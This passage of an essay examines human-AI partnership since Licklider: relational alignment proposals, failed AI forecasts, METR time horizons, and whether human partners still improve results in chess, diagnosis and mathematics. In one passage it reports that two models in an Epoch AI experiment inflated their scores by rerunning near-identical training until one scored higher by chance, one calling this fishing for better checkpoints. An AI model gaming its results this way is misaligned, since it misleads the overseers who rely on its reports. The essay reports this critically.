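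Strictly speaking, Hinton's proposal makes alignment a property of the AI, since it depends entirely on the AI's instinct. It still belongs in this section because he wants a lasting relationship and says what should sustain it once people are no longer useful.

The opposite approach, proposed on an internet forum, is to make sure that people never stop being useful. The argument for it rules out four other arrangements. If AI is an enemy, one side wins. If it is a slave, competition rewards whoever gives it more freedom. If people seal it off as an adviser, either it is of little use or they carry out its advice anyway. If it rules, nothing protects people in the long run. That leaves deep mutual integration, in which neither side can work without the other, as cells cannot work without their mitochondria. For example, an AI might be unable to move money or fire weapons without approval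 from several systems under human supervision, or unable to train well without regular feedback from many different people.

Ruling out four alternatives does not show that the fifth is stable. The same competition that frees an enslaved AI would also tempt somebody to build an AI that acts faster because it needs no human approval. An AI designed to depend on people will stay dependent only as long as everyone able to remove that dependence chooses not to. The proposal is still useful because it treats human indispensability as something people might build and defend, not as a result of their talents.

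In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the financial economist Andrew Lo and a colleague start from Butler's suggestion that machines would be kind to people because they needed them (Lo and Zhao, 2026). In their mathematical model, some copies of an AI spend part of their resources helping people, and others spend everything on making more copies. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, and if it makes people more numerous or more capable, rival AI systems benefit as well. Needing people therefore isn't enough on its own to give the helpful copies an advantage.

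Selective repair can give AI systems a reason to help people. Copies of the same AI share software and equipment, so they can all fail together. If people restore only the systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance. This resembles Kemeny's partnership, in which people kept the computers running, but here they must also choose carefully which ones to repair. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage can disappear as AI learns to restore itself, or if people stop making the effort to identify helpful systems.

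### The argument from Licklider's caveat

Licklider did not use his caveat to argue against a lasting partnership, but it supplies the materials for an argument:

1. People and machines are partners because each supplies something useful that the other lacks.
2. Machines will in time supply, by themselves, most of what people now supply.
3. So the original reason for the partnership will lapse.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "most" leaves room for a small contribution that might be important. A partnership can also outlive its original reason, as when two business partners stay friends after they sell their firm.

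The argument that machines will outgrow their partners threatens relational alignment only if three further claims are true: the change comes soon enough to matter, people lose their authority along with their usefulness, and nothing else holds the partners together. Licklider asserted none of these, and he did not ask what else could keep a machine in the relationship. A defender of relational alignment can therefore dispute one or more of these claims, and which ones depends on the proposal.

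The easiest reply for Shen and colleagues, and for Kirk and colleagues, is to dispute the timing. They study AI that people already work with and confide in, and its problems are worth solving even if the partnership ends in 20 years. Licklider took the same attitude to symbiosis. But this reply only postpones the argument, and it leaves relational alignment with a bigger problem than it left Licklider. He wanted discoveries from the partnership, and those would remain useful after it ended. If safety consists in the relationship, it ends when the relationship does.

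Kapusta and other believers in complementarity have to assume that people will keep contributing. So do those who rely on mutual teaching, who might argue, like Engelbart, that people will improve too. Kirk and colleagues' work suggests a more interesting argument. If people form their wishes during the relationship, even a brilliant machine may be unable to predict those wishes, because they don't exist yet. People would then always have something new to tell it. But a machine that shapes people's wishes can make its own predictions come true. The human contribution is real only if the wishes are still the person's own, and social reward hacking puts that in doubt.

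In the forum argument, people also keep contributing, but because of how machines are engineered. Even if machines become able to do everything that people do, people will still be necessary as long as nobody builds a machine that is allowed to act without them.

Licklider's essay also allows the view that machines may do all the thinking while people keep their authority. Zeng and colleagues take this view when they reserve the ultimate decision for people, and Kapusta does when he reserves ethics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the survival of human agency part of its aim. All of them need to answer Wiener's argument about the clever slave. Hinton hardly tries to save human authority, and his remarks of September 2026 suggest that he expects even a kind AI to take much of it.

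He disputes the first premise instead. A mother does not look after her baby because it supplies something she lacks, so a partner can stay for reasons unrelated to what the other contributes. Zeng and colleagues can make the same argument about empathy. Kirk and colleagues argue that people need to be competent for their own good, so there is a case for leaving them some of the work even when an AI would do it better. But that argument would persuade only an AI that already cared about people.

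Lo and Zhao also cast doubt on the premise that human contribution holds the partners together. In their model, people can keep supplying something that AI needs and get no kindness in return, because the AI systems that ignore them benefit as much as those that help. If they and Hinton are both right, a human contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold the partners together. Losing it would then matter less than Licklider's caveat suggests, and making one would protect people less than Butler and Kemeny supposed.

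These proposals could work after people stop being useful partners to AI, but only if people put in place beforehand whatever will sustain the relationship. Zeng and colleagues want to teach AI empathy while it is controllable, and Lo and Zhao urge people to learn to reward helpful systems while AI still depends on people. The instinct Hinton proposes also has to be in place before AI is strong enough to refuse it.

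## How long the partnership was expected to last, and how long it has lasted

If people have to put safeguards in place before AI is strong enough to refuse them, the length of the partnership matters. Supporters of relational alignment lose little by ignoring its end if that is centuries away, but if it is only a few years away, teaching an AI empathy or learning which systems to reward becomes urgent.

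### The dates that passed

Licklider's only date came from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He did not name the group or cite a report. The most likely candidate is an Air Force summer study that met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958. The biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists it among the studies he took part in, but nothing links it to the 1980 estimate, so the match is a guess. Strictly speaking, the estimate was right, because it gave only an earliest date and machines did no such thinking before then.

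Other researchers made stronger predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, made four in 1957 and gave them ten years to come true. Burck, who also collected forecasts from Samuel and Minsky, reported that Simon still stood by them three years before the deadline. Minsky made a bolder forecast in Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

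| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will discover an important new mathematical theorem | 1967 | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996; AI proved far more important results in 2026 |
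| Simon, 1957 | A computer will write music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Depends on the listener |
| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will design better machines, and science will advance explosively | 1978 | Did not happen by 1978 |
| Minsky, 1964 | People may be able to hold a reasonable conversation with a machine | 1974 | Became commonplace with ChatGPT, released in 2022 |
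| Minsky, 1964 | Computers will be smarter than people "in many ways" | 1994 | Too vague to date |
| Samuel, 1964 | Businessmen may discuss problems with computers almost as they do with employees | About 1984 | Became common in the 2020s |
| Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Did not happen by 1978 |

Some of these forecasters hedged. Good introduced his date with "For what it is worth", and by 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Minsky told Burck that the conversation might be five years away if researchers worked hard, and might never happen if they loafed.

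The 1970 forecast has no such hedge. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and then teach itself to genius level within months. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and Darrach did make mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But the other researchers Darrach asked about the prediction objected only to the timetable. Many said it would take 15 years, which would have meant 1985.

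Enthusiasm doesn't explain all the errors. Samuel thought that people would always stay on top, and he was still about 40 years too early.

### Why the machines came late

The forecasters had watched programs do well at checkers, geometry and logic, where a short list of rules defines the whole task, and many of them expected the same methods to work for the rest of thinking. Burck quotes two warier colleagues, John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge. They compared researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes "on twigs" and might yet meet trees several miles thick.

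Everyday knowledge was one obstacle. In 1970 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch". Somebody had to write every such page by hand, and there was no limit to how many the computer would need.

Engineers later avoided this problem by having programs learn from enormous amounts of text, but nobody in 1970 had the computers to do it. The robot's memory held about 7 million bits, less than one megabyte and too little to store a typical photo from a modern phone.

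The forecasters were therefore wrong about the difficulty of the work and the equipment it needed. They were less wrong about what machines would eventually do, since the chess champion, the new theorem and the conversation all arrived, about 30 to 50 years later than predicted.

### What would count as the end

The present date is still within the range Licklider gave, which allowed the interim partnership to end at any time between 1975 and 2465.

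It is unclear when the partnership began. Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems, but for decades most scientists used them for calculating and plotting, which he regarded as preparation for thinking. The partnership has lasted about 60 years if those uses count as symbiosis, but perhaps only a few if symbiosis requires help with formulating the problem.

Licklider's essay contains two possible tests for when the interim of partnership between people and computers is over. The interim could end when the two no longer make the "main intellectual advances" together or, as the study group's estimate suggests, when machines can do much of the thinking without people.

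Machines could begin to do much of the thinking long before or long after the interim ends, because the interim lasts as long as people and machines make the main advances together. Suppose that machines solve 1,000 respectable problems a year by themselves, while people and machines together make the ten discoveries that change their fields. Machines then do much of the thinking, but the interim continues. If instead the main advances of some decade were all in mathematics, and machines made them alone, the interim would be over even if machines could do little of the thinking in law or history.

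The advances test also depends on people's choices. A laboratory that insisted on human involvement in every project could prolong the interim no matter how capable its machines were.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different marker, the "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. This compares machines alone with people alone, but Licklider's interim depends on how machines alone compare with people and machines together. If, for example, the best people score 100 by themselves, the AI scores 110 and the pair scores 130, a company forced to choose should keep the AI, but it would do better to keep both. The forecasters' milestone could therefore arrive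 while the partnership was still worth having.

### Autonomous research in late 2026

The best-known measure of what AI can do alone is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The AI may take much more or less time.

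*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

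A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little more than six doublings away. Models would reach it in autumn 2028 at the current rate, or in mid-2030 at the older rate.

That calculation is less sensitive to measurement error than it may appear. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that would change the result by only about four months.

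A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. For the same models at 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, the forecast dates would be about 18 months later at the current doubling rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, models are improving more slowly at real work than on the tests, and the delay could be much longer.

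The tests also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train models on those by rewarding correct answers. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because it may take years to prove itself. METR therefore tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

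Other researchers have tested whole projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance.

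Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of having a machine work alone.

The comparison was demanding because Epoch had picked a human method already known to work, and most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. But newer models that had probably been exposed to descriptions of the method still did not fully match it, so finding the idea was not the only obstacle.

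In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' authors rejected both results. The agents thus succeeded at the work Licklider had assigned to computers but failed at the work he had assigned to people. Two projects are a very small sample, though, and authors may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own.

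Reports from AI companies show a similar division. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met the goal on time. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Two months later, the company's figures were still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

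AI can still speed up research that people direct. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (recounted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

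By the machines-alone test, the study group's condition has probably come true, about 45 years after the date the group gave. AI agents now solve many substantial problems in software and mathematics without help. By the advances test, the interim continues in AI research, where people still choose the questions and decide which answers are worth having. It is closer to ending in mathematics, where some of the year's most important proofs needed little human guidance.

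### The new dates

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

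These forecasts use the same name for different events. A typical person doesn't make the main intellectual advances, so Legg's machine could exist while human-machine teams continued to make them. A machine that passed Hassabis's test would have made one of the greatest advances in physics by itself, and the interim might not last much longer after that.

Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman researcher they forecast to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their dates largely because of METR's report on Anthropic, so their forecast depends on evidence that they, too, have seen only in part.

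Simon, Good and Minsky were wrong about when machines would match people, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the expectation that machines will outgrow the partnership. Their predicted dates would have passed without result whether machines were going to match people in 2028 or in 2128, so the failed predictions don't help anyone choose between those years.

The early forecasts show that able researchers can be confident and badly mistaken, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to trust today's predicted dates less. The early forecasters belonged to a small circle and drew on the same few programs, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to half a dozen. They also had no measured trend to extrapolate.

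More recent forecasts have had smaller errors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked a scenario that both had helped to write. It found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a year's predicted progress takes about 18 months. By comparison, Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. The same group has also underestimated progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts for fully automated coding a year or more earlier, because progress had been faster than they expected.

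Today's forecasters may be generalising from tasks that are easy to check, much as the early ones generalised from tasks that were easy to specify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration since 2024 but cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. If research judgement also proves much harder to automate than expected, the new dates will slip too. That possibility is a better argument than Minsky's record for expecting the partnership to last for decades.

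## Whether a human partner still improves the result

A partnership between people and machines could last for decades after the people had stopped contributing to it. A person may stay because the law requires a signature, or because nobody has changed the process to remove them. Finding out whether the person adds anything requires comparing the pair with the machine working alone. Comparing the pair with a person working alone is easier, but it can only show that the machine adds something. Researchers use the term synergy when a human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI would alone, and Kapusta's formula is a claim of synergy in this sense.

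### A model of correction

Suppose a machine answers a series of questions and a person reviews every answer. The machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also spoils a share *s* of its right answers by overruling them. The share that the pair gets right is:

a + (1 − a)c − as

The person helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than as. In other words, c/s must exceed a/(1 − a). Take a person who corrects 30 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers, so that c/s is 6. Over 1,000 cases:

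| Machine's accuracy (a) | c/s must exceed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 120 | 30 | +90 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3 | about 50 | about −47 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. They improve the result until the machine is right about 86 per cent of the time. Above that they make it worse, because the machine makes fewer errors for them to correct and gives more right answers that they might wrongly change.

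The numbers are only an illustration, and in practice *c* and *s* would change as the machine improved. Its remaining errors would probably be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. People who came to trust it would overrule it less, which would lower both *c* and *s*. If the person never overrules the machine, the pair does exactly as well as the machine alone.

The model also weights all errors equally, although correcting one diagnosis may do more good than spoiling several others does harm. It leaves out the work the person does before the machine answers, such as finding the facts or choosing the question.

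### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together on a task that machines eventually mastered. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player used a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he later explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. A machine can evidently narrow the gap between two players of unequal strength. But because both players had computers, the match couldn't show whether Kasparov improved on his computer's play.

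A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess was a better test, because people, computers and any mixture of the two could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He credited the amateurs' victory to a better process, since they were skilled at getting their computers to look deeply into a position.

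The tournament took place eight years after Deep Blue's victory. A machine that can beat the best human player may therefore still lose to a person working with a machine, as long as the machine playing alone makes mistakes that people can recognise. One tournament is weak evidence, though, and some of the amateurs' advantage may have come from extra calculation, since three computers can examine more positions than one.

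Human help in fast games seems to have stopped adding strength at some point in the 2010s, one to two decades after Deep Blue. In a 2014 freestyle event, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, mixed teams won 53 games and unaided engines won 42, though these totals depend partly on how many of each took part. In a similar event in 2017, an engine called Zor came first. The date of the change is approximate because few events compared mixed teams with equally powerful engines playing alone.

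Correspondence chess gives the human partner days to consider a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines. Players still choose their openings and decide which lines the engine should examine longest. But nearly all games at the top level now end in draws, so there are hardly any errors left to correct. This may mean that the people add nothing, or that engines have come so close to perfect play that no partner could add anything.

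Wiener expected that as machines improved, people would still be better at a higher level of the task. Chess players did move up, from choosing moves to choosing between the suggestions of several programs, but eventually there was no higher level at which they could improve the result. Science may have more levels, because nobody has fixed its rules or settled what counts as success.

### Experiments with teams

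In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread).

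Results depended on which partner was stronger. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the team scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the people alone. When the AI alone did better, the team scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone.

Two experiments in the collection show the difference well, because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
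|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, a team beats it only if the share of the AI's errors that people correct (c) is more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they spoil (s). In the bird task, the AI got 270 of every 1,000 cases wrong and the team got 170 more right than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the errors. In the hotel task, the team got 40 fewer right per 1,000, so people must have spoiled at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers. They could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

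The AI in these experiments is old, so the average loss is weak evidence about today's systems. The finding that the effect of pairing depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task is more likely to carry over. If it does, improving the AI will move tasks from the group where a human partner improves the result to the group where one makes it worse, unless people also get better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

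Teams lost on decisions but gained 0.19 standard deviations on creative tasks such as writing. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* more confidently reports that teams tend to do worse than AI alone in judgement and decisions but gain from working together in creating content and formulating problems. The 2024 figures are too limited to establish this, but if it is right, Licklider chose a task well suited to partnership when he asked computers to help formulate problems.

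*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the hope of human-AI synergy back to Licklider and describes true synergy as still uncommon. According to the paper, AI usually helps people do better than they would alone, but the pair rarely outperforms the better of the two working alone.

### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Licklider listed diagnosis, and not only medical diagnosis, among the functions in which the computer would play a secondary role. In medicine, the computer may already have the primary role.

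A Microsoft study that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 tested the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a series of steps in which a doctor or an AI decided which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", had the full case and revealed only what the doctor or the AI asked for.

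Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of the hardest cases, against 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47. In the 2025 version, the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) put the later advantage at more than double. The size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers equip the doctors, and in practice a generalist could also consult a specialist.

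The published comparison is between doctors and a machine, so it doesn't show what the two would achieve together. The correction model gives a rough estimate of how many of the machine's errors doctors would have to correct to improve the result. In 1,000 of the hardest cases, MAI-DxO would be wrong in 170. If doctors changed 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, they would lose about 42 diagnoses and have to correct a quarter of its errors to make up for that. Doctors solved 36 per cent of all the cases, but the ones the machine gets wrong are probably harder than average. For the emergency cases, doctors would need to correct only a fifth of the errors, and their own score is higher. Human help therefore looks more plausible in ordinary medicine than in the difficult cases that make headlines.

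Several trials have put doctors and AI together, though with other systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them:

- In a trial of diagnosis by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 did strongly by itself.
- In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. They did not outperform GPT-4 alone.
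- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Again the pair showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center announced its trial, the second of these, in *Better Together* (2025). The title fits the comparison between doctors with and without AI, but not the comparison with AI alone.

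Failing to show that the pair is better doesn't prove that it is worse, especially in a small trial. But if doctors reliably caught the AI's mistakes and added few of their own, at least one of the three trials should have shown some sign of it.

Studies of how doctors respond to flawed AI advice suggest why their corrections add so little. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them pictures that explained the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained important errors.

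This raises a difficulty for *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, which treats explanation as the first step towards a team whose members understand each other. An explanation improves a team only if it makes people more inclined to accept the machine's right answers than its wrong ones. If it makes them more inclined to accept any answer, they overrule fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors.

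#### What happens when doctors get used to it

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists read over 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

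The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists got better at working with the AI, or just because they checked it less. To tell which, one would need to know who was right when they disagreed. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans done within 30 days. The AI may have been right from the start in many of those cases. But treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks, so in some of them the radiologist may have been right and the clot had cleared by the follow-up scan.

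Working with the AI did make the hospital system's radiologists faster. Each read nearly twice as many scans per month, with no change in how many patients died. But a hospital can't decide from this gain in speed whether the radiologist or the AI should have the final say.

#### When the machine corrects the doctor

The model applies equally well when a doctor answers first and the machine supplies the correction. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that advice from an AI led doctors to correct between 35 and 47 per cent of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the doctor. The advice also sometimes led them to abandon a right answer. It helped most with the rarest diseases, where doctors are least reliable on their own, much as the computers in León helped Topalov more than Kasparov.

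Studies like this are useful to hospitals that intend to keep their doctors in charge, but they can't show whether doctors still improve the result, because they measure how much the AI helps the doctor. The randomised trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) has the same limitation. Doctors diagnosed five cases unaided and then reconsidered them, some with only the internet and others with both the internet and a specialised AI. The trial's main measure was the doctors' accuracy. It also recorded how closely each doctor's confidence matched their success, which matters for a partner whose job is to know when to overrule a machine.

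According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center plan a hospital trial to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of doctors. Even this trial may not settle whether a human partner still improves the result. A third group, in which doctors work with the system, would provide more evidence on that question than the other two groups together.

In a hospital, a person would also have to examine the patient and notice what the patient hasn't mentioned. The simulation removed this work because its Gatekeeper answers every question promptly from a complete record. Real medical records can supply some of the missing information, but only what someone thought worth writing down. A study in *Science* in April 2026 compared emergency room diagnoses by doctors and by OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model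 did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient whose worsening condition the AI traced to a history of lupus in the medical records.

A doctor could therefore be essential for observing the patient but add nothing to the diagnosis. Licklider would have disliked this arrangement, since he had complained that SAGE's operators were mostly helping the machine.

### Mathematics in 2026

In diagnosis, the person mostly reviews what the machine has already produced. Mathematicians can also contribute by deciding where to look, which the correction model leaves out. Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, allow a rough comparison of AI with and without a mathematician's guidance.

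The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a formula called the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of ½, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. In the first attempt, which became public in August 2026, a team at Anthropic asked its AI, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the problem. Scientific American reports that Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis itself and turned to a related question, what share of the zeros can be proved to have a real part of ½. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent do. Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent, but the hypothesis remained unproved.

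In the second attempt, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge began with a simplified "toy" problem in which he could see two quite different ideas working together. He looked for a similar situation in the real problem and guided Claude there. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude surprised him in this way dozens of times. In his favourite example, the argument needed a long chain of constructions, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

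Claude failed without Alpöge's guidance and succeeded with it, but the guidance may not have made the difference, because other things had also changed between the two attempts. Anthropic had released a stronger model by November, and Alpöge's timeline starts with an idea that OpenAI had just published. Alpöge's account is also the only detailed evidence of who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Still, he describes a specific contribution, which was choosing the analogy that the proof would follow. Without it, Claude might have needed much longer or tried a different approach.

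The human role was smaller, or at least later, in a result on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The number of steps taken by the best earlier method that didn't rely on random choices was proportional to the size of the network times a factor that hardly grows. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which nobody had been able to do for decades.

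Three authors quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* take no credit for the main ideas in their paper, which they say were "entirely generated by AI", with very little human intellectual intervention. They verified the AI's work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, adds that his wife had spent about two years on the same problem.

Compared with Licklider's division of labour, the roles look like this:

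| Work | Licklider, 1960 | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | People | People, in 1859 | People, decades ago |
| Finding the main ideas | People | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | AI |
| Working out the details | Computer | Mostly Claude | AI |
| Checking the result | People | A proof-checking program | The three authors |
| Simplifying and explaining | Not on his list | Only just begun | The three authors |

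Machines now do most of the tasks in the second row, which includes forming hypotheses, the work Licklider thought would make the human contribution "leading". In the spanning-tree paper, people took on the work in the last row instead. Turing predicted something similar when he said that intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines.

Not every paper of that month fits the pattern. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on a related problem, reports that its authors developed the central ideas in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. That is much closer to the colleague Licklider hoped a computer could be. In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), AI models helped to develop some of the proofs and write the text, which sounds more like his idea of an assistant. Such statements can't show whether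 the people improved the work, because nobody knows what the AI would have produced without them. They do show that in November 2026 mathematicians had not settled on one way of dividing the work with AI.

Simplifying a proof that nobody can follow makes it more useful to mathematicians, because they can then build on it. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of the proofs settled a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career on. She complained that the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

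Her complaint suggests that mathematicians can still help by explaining proofs, but machines may take over that work too. When she couldn't find a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper. People remain the best judges of whether they have understood an explanation, even if machines become better at writing one.

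### Better teams

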